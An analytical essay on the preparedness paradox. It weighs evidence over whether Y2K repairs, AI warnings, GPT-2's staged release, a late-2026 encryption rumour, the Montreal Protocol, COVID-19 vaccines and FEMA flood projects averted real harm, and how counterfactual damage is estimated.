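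Koskinen had made a stronger claim in the January 18 interview that mentions elevators. He said that if nobody had done any more work after early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on January 3 and payroll systems would have failed. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its "intelligent systems" would have stopped. But these examples compare the repairs with doing nothing at all, which hardly any critic wanted. Critics wanted to repair the most important systems in advance and the rest when they broke, and Koskinen's examples are much less informative about that policy.

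Koskinen's witnesses were also the people who had done the repairs. Government Executive's *House bids adieu to the Y2K problem* (2000) quotes Representative Stephen Horn, who led one of the subcommittees, as saying, "Was that money well spent? Of course it was." As evidence, he said that companies had also spent heavily and that their boards would not have let them waste the money. Computerworld's *Congress fed Y2K spending justified* reported that the subcommittee did not know whether the government had wasted any money and would probably never investigate.

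### What the public thought

Gallup asked 622 American adults about the Y2K warnings on December 28, 1999. In Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*, 59% called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% called them an unnecessary overreaction, with a margin of error of four percentage points. The 38% doesn't measure the preparedness paradox, because these people answered before they could see how quiet January would be. To detect the paradox, Gallup would have had to ask the same question again afterward and find that a larger share called the warnings an overreaction.

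The poll also found that only 37% of respondents thought major problems were likely in the United States, while 70% thought they were likely in other countries.

### The skeptics' case

The skeptics' best argument is that the other countries did well too. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, pointed to Italy, which many considered the least prepared of the developed countries. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and it confined repairs to critical systems. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments began to withdraw nonessential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Australia's own Treasury was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risk, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. None of these countries suffered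 serious disruption.

Small firms had a similar experience. In early 1999, half of America's small and medium-sized businesses and more than 90% of doctors' offices had not yet addressed the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Few of them reported trouble in 2000. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, replied that firms don't report problems they can fix quickly. It noted that more than 70% of companies in surveys had Y2K glitches before the date change, and that the public noticed almost none of these glitches. Quiggin took this as support for "fix on failure," which means repairing a system only after it breaks. If most companies had already encountered the bug and fixed it with little public notice, waiting was a reasonable policy for most systems.

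Quiggin had argued before the rollover, in the Australian press in September 1999, that the bug might never cause harm. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, so by this reasoning there should be none in 2000 either. This argument is better against the last year of spending than against the earlier years, because American agencies had been repairing their systems since 1995, and a calm 1999 doesn't show what unrepaired systems would have done.

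Quiggin also explained why sensible companies might overspend, which weakens Horn's argument. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money, but would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything broke. A manager who repaired everything could always say that the repairs had worked. Koskinen described the same pressure, saying that no executive could have excused a major failure by pointing to the money saved.

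### The replies

Defenders of the repairs have three explanations for the calm in Italy and elsewhere. The first is that software makers distributed their patches worldwide, and multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and factories, so people who did nothing benefited from the work of others. Quiggin answered that this doesn't fit the official account, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. That objection is sound for machinery but not for standard software, where one patch can serve every customer. Quiggin also asked why Australia hadn't saved its money by copying Italy. Somebody had to write the patches, but Australia could have left that to other countries.

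Another explanation is that countries that started late could learn from those that started early. By mid-1999 a chemical company could read an American brochure that listed which of its systems were at risk, and nobody needed to test elevators again. Tools also improved. Repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and experts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored. The center used this to explain why spending varied so much between countries. Its spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems, ranges from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. A fall from $1.50 to three cents is fiftyfold, so cheaper repairs could account for much of that gap. Some latecomers also set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. If this explanation is right,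 Italy did more than its spending suggests, but others could have saved a lot of money by waiting, provided their systems were small enough to repair in a few months. Koskinen insisted that the big banks' systems were too large for that.

The remaining explanation is that other countries depended less on computers. Koskinen said that many of the world's power and telephone systems turned out to use analog controls, which the bug could not affect. Quiggin accepted that the explanation might hold for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He added that countries with older computers should have suffered more, because the bug was worst in old software.

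Italy didn't escape completely. The Senate committee listed computer failures at courts in Naples and Venice, a system in Bari that erased its data for 1999, and problems in 20 small towns. It also listed malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. If that figure is accurate, "did little and fared well" is too simple. But people could repair most of these failures within days, as Quiggin expected.

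### What would settle the argument

Unlike most prevented harms, Year 2000 failures could be tested for in advance. An engineer could copy an unrepaired system, set its clock to December 31, 1999, and see what happened at midnight. Many programmers ran such tests, and their results would be the best evidence of what the repairs prevented, but few reached the public in a form anyone could check. In *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) dismissed reports of alarming tests as anecdotes. When he returned to the subject twenty years later in *Y2K*, a software engineer replied that his team had found faults that would have affected laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. His account is plausible, but it is also an anecdote. An agency that had collected test results in 1999, along with the cost of each repair, could have answered its critics much better.

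The next best evidence would compare similar organizations that did and didn't make repairs. The Senate committee's list contains a few such comparisons. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to one payment program charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade lost access to its accounts. Businesses that had upgraded apparently avoided these problems, so the patches did prevent some harm. But the firms that hadn't upgraded don't seem to have suffered a catastrophe. A proper study would have followed a large sample of such firms and added up their losses.

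Australia's final report on the Year 2000 problem ran to 17 pages and the US President's Council's to about 30, and neither compared costs with benefits. Stuart Umpleby, a management scholar, said that several before-and-after studies were under way at the time, but Quiggin wrote 25 years later that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed research and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

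Still, Quiggin agrees that the repairs were a success for large organizations whose essential systems needed correct dates. He objects to the rest of the spending, and cites instructions to check microwave ovens at an Australian agency whose board he sat on. The evidence seems to support him on the ovens and Koskinen on the banks, but nobody can say how much of the hundreds of billions spent went to each kind of work. People who said in January 2000 that the calm proved the bug was a hoax had fallen for the preparedness paradox. Quiggin's argument avoids that mistake because it rests on what happened to those who didn't prepare.

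### AI as "the new Y2K"

Commentators have compared fear of AI to Y2K since at least May 2023, when the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Hype about AI is overblown* (2023) recalled the "hysteria" of 1998 and 1999. The comparison returned in the second half of 2026. In August, Willies (2026) wrote in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* that the bug was real but fear of it had created a spending frenzy, which corporations were now repeating with AI. In September, two days after President Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax, Strom (2026) suggested in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* that somebody had planned the panic, but admitted there was "no direct proof." In November, Smith (2026) made the comparison in the headline *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*.

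People who use "Y2K" to mean a false alarm take one side of an unsettled argument. The columnist Peggy Noonan, who was worried about AI, did this in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, which urged readers to treat AI as "Y2K, only real." If Koskinen was right about Y2K, then calling AI the new Y2K is a reason to start a large and expensive repair program.

The analogy holds in some ways. In both cases the public has to rely on experts to judge a technical danger, and some of the people giving warnings stand to profit from them. Officials risk more blame for restricting too little than for restricting too much, at least until the restrictions become expensive. If AI causes no disaster, both the people who warned of one and the people who doubted it will claim they were right, as they did in 2000. The wave of security patches in November 2026 especially resembles Y2K, because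 programmers knew what the flaws were and how to repair them.

But most of the dangers people fear from AI are harder to test for than Y2K was. Y2K was a known fault, and anyone with access to a program could look for two-digit years in it and move the clock forward to see what happened. There is no similar test for whether a criminal will use a model to attack a hospital next year, or whether a future model will deceive the people who run it. Researchers can test what today's models do in a laboratory, but they can't tell from the results what people will do with the models or how later ones will behave.

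Y2K also had a deadline, which Koskinen later called "immutable" in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020). The deadline made people finish the work, and it tested the forecasts. Gartner expected some failures as late as 2003, but after a few weeks it was clear that civilization had not collapsed, and the Senate committee and the international center both closed by March 1. No date will settle the argument about AI this way, because skeptics can always point out that a disaster hasn't happened yet, and people who expect one can always say it is still to come. An institution that guards against AI harms therefore has no obvious day to declare success and close.

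Finally, engineers agreed that four-digit years would fix the Y2K bug, though they argued about how many systems to repair. Quiggin himself noted that, apart from the chips, a complete solution was feasible but very expensive. Experts disagree about both the danger of AI and the remedy, and existing safeguards reduce some risks without removing them. Y2K also got easier to fix with time, because the tools improved and the bug stayed the same. AI models, however, keep changing, and criminals look for ways around each new safeguard.

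This matters most for fix on failure, the policy that follows from the skeptics' reading of Y2K. Waiting works when a failure is easy to notice, does little damage and can be undone, as when a water company prints the wrong year on its bills. It may well be the right policy for many everyday AI errors, but it is a poor one for an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Quiggin made an exception for critical systems that had to work without interruption, which he thought organizations should repair in advance. Anyone applying his argument to AI has to decide which risks call for the same exception.

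## Threat inflation and claims that cannot be tested

Quiggin accepted that the Year 2000 bug was real and objected mainly to how much people spent on it. But many AI skeptics doubt the danger itself. They accuse AI companies and security officials of threat inflation, or presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. They argue that people who warn of disaster make claims nothing could disprove, that they profit from the warnings, and that such warnings have a very poor record.

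### Tigers and repellent

To skeptics, AI companies' claims about preventing harm seem impossible to test because the companies could use any outcome to support them. They could cite a calm year as evidence that their safeguards worked, and a disaster as evidence that the world needs more of them.

The political scientist John Mueller has argued for decades that Americans exaggerate threats to their security. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) discusses the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. If humanity survives the decade, he writes, those who made the claim can "proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right."

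Mueller is correct that survival, like other quiet periods, would hardly test the claim. If one person puts the risk over ten years at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, surviving those ten years would favor the lower estimate by only 1.11 to one.

Low-probability forecasts are much easier to test in large numbers than one at a time. If a forecaster gives each of 29 unrelated events a 10% chance and none of them happens, the forecaster is probably exaggerating, because the chance of that would be less than 5% if the forecasts were accurate. Critics can therefore ask people who fear extinction for forecasts about smaller and earlier events, such as whether an AI-run attack will shut down a hospital network before a given date. The answers would show whether these people understand where AI is heading, though they wouldn't measure the risk of extinction.

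Tiger repellent is easy to test in a place that has tigers. Similarly, a company can test a filter by sending its model the same dangerous requests with the filter on and with it off. This shows whether the filter works, but not how many criminals would have tried to make such requests.

Skeptics can make untestable claims too. If someone takes every calm year as proof that AI is harmless and dismisses every incident as an ordinary bug or crime, no evidence could prove them wrong. Mueller doesn't name any event that would change his mind.

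### How many attacks would justify the cost

Mueller's earlier work with the engineer Mark Stewart contains a better answer to untestable claims. In the decade after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent more than $1 trillion extra on domestic security, and nobody knew how many attacks this had prevented. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart calculated how many it would have had to prevent to be worth the money. Spending breaks even when

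attacks per year × loss per attack × share of risk removed = yearly cost

They put the extra cost at about $75 billion a year and assumed that the new measures removed 45% of the risk. Suppose each attack would cause $100 million in losses, as they assumed for the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010 had it succeeded. The spending would then have been worthwhile only if, without any of these protections, at least 75 billion / (100 million × 0.45), or about 1,667, such attacks would have succeeded each year, which is more than four a day.

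The country had far fewer than four attacks a day before 2001, when it spent far less on security. The danger may have grown since then, but hardly by enough to produce four a day. So if an official replied that attacks were rare because the security worked, Mueller and Stewart could cast serious doubt on that claim without knowing exactly what would have happened otherwise.

The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. For an AI disaster that cost $10 trillion, the same spending would break even if one were expected every 60 years. Experience can't rule that out, since it would take nearly 180 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the risk was lower. Mueller and Stewart's method therefore works well for fraud or ordinary hacking but poorly for rare catastrophes. They would answer that officials who dwell on the worst case usually forget to ask how likely it is. That is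 a fair criticism, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the worst case is for AI.

### Who gains from a warning

On December 5, 2026, The New York Times published "The Fake A.I. Freakout We Fall for Every Time," an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. As Parekh (2026) recounts in the newsletter *AI*, Tufekci describes a cycle in which alarming news about AI spreads and the leading companies then call for laws to "pace the frontier," or slow down the most advanced development. She supports regulation but thinks the rules these companies propose would mostly hold back their competitors. One of her examples is the outages of November 2026, which many people blamed on an AI-enabled attack but which turned out to come from old, brittle software. She says the companies profit from such panics, though she can't prove that they engineer them.

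Stock prices give her some support. On the morning of November 30, at the height of a rumor that AI had broken a common form of encryption, Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation of advanced AI, and the company's shares jumped. Two days later Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, told people "do not ignore this" about a government warning on encryption. According to Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, he then retreated to advising them to follow the official guidelines. Cloudflare's shares rose, and Parekh reports that those of three other security companies rose by 14–18% the next day.

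Other writers make the accusation more bluntly. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story the industry itself has imposed. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something."

A warning from someone who stands to gain by it may be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same warning from someone who doesn't. Suppose a disinterested expert would give a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The expert's warning is then nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If a company that stands to gain would give the same warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, its warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. A company's motives are therefore a good reason to want evidence besides its word,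 but they matter much less once outsiders can examine that evidence.

AI companies also have a motive to play down danger, because customers and governments prefer products they think are safe. According to Tufekci, the companies stressed the risk of extinction to the Biden White House and switched to business themes for President Trump. If so, neither frequent warnings nor a lack of them is a good guide to the actual danger.

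Tufekci also argues that if the leading companies were really worried, they could slow down by themselves. Anthropic did so for six weeks, while asking for a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Asking for such a law is weak evidence of bad faith, because no company can stop the race alone, and a sincere company would want a rule for everyone as much as a cynical one would. The delay probably cost Anthropic money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, though holding a model back can also advertise how powerful it is.

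### Predictions that failed

Most of Mueller's essay is about the record of past warnings. After World War I, in which armies used poison gas on a large scale, the British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In World War II, armies almost never used chemical weapons. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. The Cold War instead ended with hardly a shot fired. Mueller thinks that alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an undated commentary from the American think tank CSIS, uses famine and overpopulation as its examples. Writers in the early 1970s thought that the planet could not sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion.

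Based on this record, someone who knew nothing about AI except that prominent people were predicting catastrophe should expect them to be wrong. But the record is weaker evidence against such predictions than it seems, because Mueller and CSIS list predictions that failed. A fair test would start with all the serious warnings from some period, including those that came true, such as the many warnings of a pandemic before 2020.

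Some of the predicted disasters may also have failed to happen because people acted on the warnings. Fear of famine was one reason foundations and governments paid for the new varieties of wheat and rice that greatly increased Asia's harvests. Fear of nuclear war led the superpowers to set up a hotline and sign arms treaties. Mueller himself quotes with approval a New York Times editorial saying that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If society did restrain nuclear weapons, the warnings probably helped it decide to, so it is odd to count them simply as mistakes.

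This reply is easy to abuse, because someone could use it to excuse every failed prediction, and then no outcome could show that the predictions were wrong. It needs evidence of who acted on the warning and how their action reduced the danger. Even with that evidence, it can't defend a prediction as absolute as Morgenthau's. He said that nothing could prevent the war, so he was wrong even if arms control prevented it.

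Bregman (2026) points out in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that for ten years critics who called AI a con or a bubble kept predicting that it would stop improving, while a small group that sounded absurd kept being right. The models of late 2026 clearly support his point about progress. But correctly predicting how capable AI will become is only modest evidence of skill at predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe.

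### GPT-2

Skeptics often cite OpenAI's release of GPT-2 as a case of an AI company raising a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news articles, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and in November it released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (numbers learned in training).

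Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and obstructing science. In August two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of similar size, made using about $50,000 worth of computing, so withholding OpenAI's model no longer kept much from the public.

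When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse," although its research partners had found that misuse was possible. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave its writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but hardly anyone seems to have done so.

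OpenAI concluded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that releasing GPT-2 in stages had given people time to study the risks, but skeptics concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

From November 2019 anyone could download the full model, and still no wave of fake news followed. This is better evidence than the low level of misuse before then, which the delay might have caused. The delay can't have prevented much misuse if there was so little once it ended, unless people had used the nine months to build good defenses. They don't seem to have done this. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. The warning about this particular model therefore looks like a false alarm. There is somewhat more evidence for the broader worry. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that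 it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its newer models, though none had reached a large audience.

OpenAI did handle its uncertainty well. It called the staged release an experiment, admitted it might be the wrong decision, promised to review it in six months, and lifted the restriction when the misuse did not appear.

### The encryption rumor of November 2026

RSA encryption protects much of online banking, shopping and messaging. It works because computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but, as far as anyone has shown, can't recover the primes from a large enough product. In October 2026, people began speculating that an AI company had secretly found a way to do this. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he trusted the rumors he had heard, though he had not seen the work, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?*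 (2026). Two days later he added that the breakthrough he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems."

That reassurance did not stop the rumor. Over the weekend an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts that promised a "forthcoming statement." Elon Musk said he had heard from "a few people" that a company might have cracked RSA. On Monday, November 30, Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing the claim, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*. People online told each other to fill water jugs and print their documents. Musk was repeating hearsay and the agency was responding to the rumor, although each new report seemed to confirm the last.

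That evening Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. None of the papers was about RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, explains that one paper described a new quantum attack and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with more than 300 digits, against even the weakest versions of the standards. The best attacks already known need vastly fewer operations, though still far too many to carry out. The new attack matters because it becomes more competitive with older ones as certain parts of the system get larger, and because researchers will probably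 improve it. CIRG advised organizations to continue moving to the post-quantum standards.

Other experts agreed. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for a security firm, Ryan (2026) said the results don't break lattice cryptography. On December 3, NIST (2026), the American agency that sets the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

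On December 1, the episode looked like a false alarm. But the next day three American government bodies said that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use," as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum encryption. On December 5, the day of Tufekci's essay, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice papers, in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet."

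The companies did not name the affected systems. Soghoian (2026) collects the clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used alternative to RSA, was broken. However, cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks that nobody could carry out in practice. Another specialist inferred something similar from the NSA's guidance. Prince advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

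The rumor was wrong about the papers and remains unproven about RSA, but AI companies had found undisclosed weaknesses in encryption that people use every day. Tufekci was right that the papers did not justify the panic, but her complaint that Anthropic could have ended the rumor with a single post is less convincing now. Anthropic could have said that its papers did not concern RSA. But if it already knew about the other weaknesses, as seems likely, it could not honestly have told people that today's encryption was sound. The companies won't publish exactly when they made the discoveries, so nobody outside can be sure what Anthropic knew at the time.

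Anthropic and OpenAI also claim that finding weaknesses early prevents harm by giving defenders time to act. That holds only if somebody else would have found the same weaknesses and used them before the repairs were finished. Tufekci's own comments to readers partly support the companies. She points out that the mathematics is the same in every country and that pausing the leading American companies wouldn't stop others from discovering it. Soghoian, however, fears that rushed repairs could take down important systems, because they would lack the years of planning and testing that went into the Year 2000 repairs.

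### Telling prevention from a false alarm

People who give warnings can make them easier to judge by recording a forecast in advance, with a date, a probability and the action that would change the outcome. For example, an expert might forecast that any large bank still using a certain kind of encryption in 2029 has a 5% chance that year of a theft that exploits the weakness. If some banks switch and others don't, those that don't become a comparison group. If 200 banks haven't switched and none suffers such a theft, the forecast was almost certainly too high, even if the banks that switched say that switching saved them. A dated forecast also keeps the expert from quietly changing the claim later and skeptics from insisting that they knew the outcome all along. Aaronson's remark of November 27 was a modest example, made three days before the papers appeared and accurate about them.

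Whoever gives a warning should also say what would make them withdraw it. OpenAI set itself a six-month review for GPT-2. During the encryption rumor, the small news outlet America 2.0 rated the evidence that RSA had been broken as "low" and listed what would raise the rating. A published method or a statement from an AI company would raise it to "mixed," a check by outside cryptographers or a repeatable demonstration to "credible," and repeatable breaks of full-size keys to "confirmed." Readers could see that Musk's remark met none of these conditions. The list doesn't make clear how to treat the December 5 statement, in which two AI companies admitted to finding weaknesses without saying whether RSA had them. Skeptics could publish a similar list. Mueller, for instance, could say what AI-caused disaster, short of extinction, would persuade him that the alarm was justified.

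Finally, outsiders need to be able to examine the evidence. Anthropic showed the lattice results to members of CIRG two weeks before publication and released proofs that a computer can check. The panel could estimate the cost of the attack for itself, and the argument about those papers was largely over within a day. Outsiders cannot check the secret findings this way. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details had to promise not to discuss them. He also notes that NIST's expression of confidence seems to cover only the published work.

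The secrecy has a good reason, since publishing an attack before people have repaired their systems would help criminals. But a company can sometimes prove that it has found a weakness without revealing how to exploit it. If it could break full-size RSA keys, it could factor numbers chosen by its critics and publish only the answers. This wouldn't work for a weakness that makes an attack easier but still impractical. The company could instead show its work to independent cryptographers and let them publish their conclusions. Soghoian makes a similar recommendation, that the government should brief such experts and allow them to talk. Once the systems are repaired, most of the reason for secrecy disappears. The companies could then release their methods and the dates of their discoveries, and other researchers could work out whether an attacker could have used them.

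## How other fields estimate disasters that did not happen

Even if AI companies published everything they know about the encryption weaknesses they found, outsiders would still have to estimate how much damage attackers would otherwise have done. Atmospheric scientists, epidemiologists and disaster agencies have the same problem, and have estimated ozone losses, deaths and flood damage that never happened. Some of these estimates are fairly reliable, while others may be wrong by a factor of ten.

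### The ozone layer without a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, and its later amendments stopped nearly all CFC production.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals. They used a computer model of how sunlight, winds and chemical reactions affect one another throughout the atmosphere. They let production of the chemicals grow by 3% every year and kept the model's physics and chemistry the same. The difference in ozone between that world and ours is the loss that regulation prevented.

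The basic chemistry is simple. Ultraviolet light breaks up CFC molecules high in the atmosphere and frees chlorine atoms, which then react with ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another, so a single atom can destroy thousands.

In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The real loss so far is a few percent. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes. Ozone in the lower stratosphere above the tropics hardly changes until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because changes in the circulation cool the tropical air enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Someone who measured only this part of the atmosphere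 would have seen little change for more than 70 years and could not have predicted the collapse from the trend.

These results are credible because scientists can measure the reactions in a laboratory and observe them over Antarctica every year, and chlorine would behave the same way in a world without the treaty. A team led by Martyn Chipperfield at the University of Leeds later made a similar comparison using each year's actual weather. The team found that without the treaty, an ozone hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

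The assumption about growth is less certain, because it depends on what people would have done. At 3% a year, production would have been ten times as high in 2065 as in 1987, but at 1% it would only have doubled. The figure for 2020 depends less on the growth rate, because growth would have had less time to compound. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so there would probably have been some limits even without a treaty. The 67% figure therefore describes a world with no regulation at all, which would probably have been worse than a world without the Montreal Protocol. Richard Stolarski, who co-wrote the paper, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work so well but had been "pretty naive about the politics."

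AI risk has no equations like these. Researchers can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but no known law connects this to the number of break-ins. Criminals also change their plans when someone blocks them, which chemical reactions don't do.

### Lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines

Epidemiologists have equations for how diseases spread, but the results depend on how people behave. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) used officially reported deaths to estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 8, 2020, and December 8, 2021. Their estimate rises to 19.8 million when they use excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal years. Excess deaths include many COVID-19 deaths that nobody recorded as such.

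Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues estimated in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved* that COVID-19 vaccination averted only 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024. The version published in a medical journal in 2025 kept this figure, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*.

The disagreement is even larger than it looks, because the lower figure covers almost four years. Ioannidis and colleagues place 1.4 million of the lives saved in the Omicron period, which began in late 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million for the period before it, which is roughly the year that Watson and colleagues studied. The two estimates for that year differ by a factor of 13, or 18 based on excess deaths.

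Watson and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to COVID-19 deaths in each of 185 countries and territories. They used it to estimate how readily the virus would have spread in each place at each point in time if nobody had been immune. They then removed the vaccines from the model and reran it with everything else unchanged. The version based on excess deaths estimated 31.4 million deaths in the first year of vaccination without vaccines and 11.6 million with them.

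The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that everything except vaccination stays the same. Many rich countries lifted their restrictions in 2021 because most adults were vaccinated. In the simulation, these countries lift them on the same dates without any vaccine, and enormous numbers of people die. Real governments would probably have kept the restrictions, and many people would have stayed at home whatever the government did. Watson and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had not tried to adjust for it because such reactions are hard to predict. As an odd result, vaccines appear to have saved fewer lives in countries such as New Zealand, which continued to keep the virus out.

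Ioannidis and colleagues did not simulate an epidemic. They divided people into groups, mainly by age, and multiplied four numbers for each group:

lives saved = vaccinated people × share who would have caught the virus × share of those who would have died × vaccine effectiveness

For the period before Omicron, they assumed that 20% of these people would have caught the virus without vaccines and that vaccination prevented 75% of deaths.

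Vaccine effectiveness can't explain much of the gap, since raising it from 75% to 100% in the formula would increase the estimate by only a third. The share of people infected matters more, because the estimate would be five times as high if everyone would have caught the virus. But even with both changes, the estimate would be about 7.2 million, half of Watson and colleagues' lower figure.

The most important cause of the rest of the gap is probably the fatality rate. Ioannidis and colleagues think the earlier study used rates that were too high, especially for the elderly. The studies also differ on who got the vaccine. Watson and colleagues assumed that countries vaccinated the people at highest risk first and then worked down by age, while Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that 46% of people in every age group over 30 had a dose before catching the virus. They also assumed that vaccinating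 someone who had already had the virus did only a fifth as much good. The formula ignores the fact that vaccines also slow the spread of the virus, but this explains little of the gap, because 79% of the deaths averted in Watson and colleagues' larger estimate came from direct protection.

No single assumption has to be wildly wrong to produce such a gap. If two studies differ by a factor of 2.4 on each of three numbers, all in the same direction, their results will differ by a factor of almost 14.

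The true figure for the first year is probably in between. Hardly any government would have reopened on schedule without a vaccine, but 20% seems a low share of infections for a year in which the Delta variant spread around the world. Neither study's margin of error reflects this uncertainty well. Watson and colleagues' range of 13.7 to 15.9 million for their lower estimate is narrow because it leaves out the chance that governments and the public would have acted differently.

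Later research can rely on a disputed assumption from an earlier study. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, calculated that each dollar spent on developing and delivering the vaccines returned between $59.70 and $809, depending on how one values health. They took the number of deaths averted from Watson and colleagues' model, which assumes that restrictions stay as they were. As they point out, this also leaves out the benefit of ending lockdowns sooner. Even if the benefits were 18 times smaller, the vaccines would still look like a good investment, with the lowest estimate at about three dollars returned for each dollar spent.

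An AI company could use a similar formula to estimate how many attacks its filter prevented, by multiplying the number of blocked requests by the share that would have led to a successful attack. It knows the number of blocked requests from its own records, but it has no equivalent of the infection surveys and death records that epidemiologists used. Its estimate of the share would therefore be much closer to a guess than anything in the vaccine studies.

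### Replaying a flood

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps American communities raise buildings above flood level, or buy them and tear them down. After a flood, it sometimes carries out a loss-avoidance study. FEMA estimates the damage that would have occurred without a project, subtracts the damage that did occur, and compares the savings with the project's cost.

FEMA did this in coastal Texas after Hurricane Harvey, which brought record rainfall in August 2017. The first step in such a study is to find out how high the water rose at each address and how deep it would have been inside the original building. Analysts then estimate the cost of repairing a building flooded to that depth, replacing its contents and housing its occupants elsewhere. One part of the Texas study covers 33 buildings:

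| Depth of water | Buildings | Building damage | Contents | Displacement | Total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 feet | 28 | $1,294,093 | $776,456 | $924,840 | $2,995,389 |
| 2 to 5 feet | 5 | $693,264 | $346,632 | $743,175 | $1,783,071 |
| Total | 33 | $1,987,357 | $1,123,088 | $1,668,015 | $4,778,460 |

The average loss avoided is about $107,000 per building in the first row and $357,000 in the second, so an error of a foot or two in depth can change the result a lot. The figures also look more exact than they are. Damage to contents is exactly 60% of building damage in the first row and 50% in the second, which suggests that the analysts applied standard ratios and did not know what was in each building.

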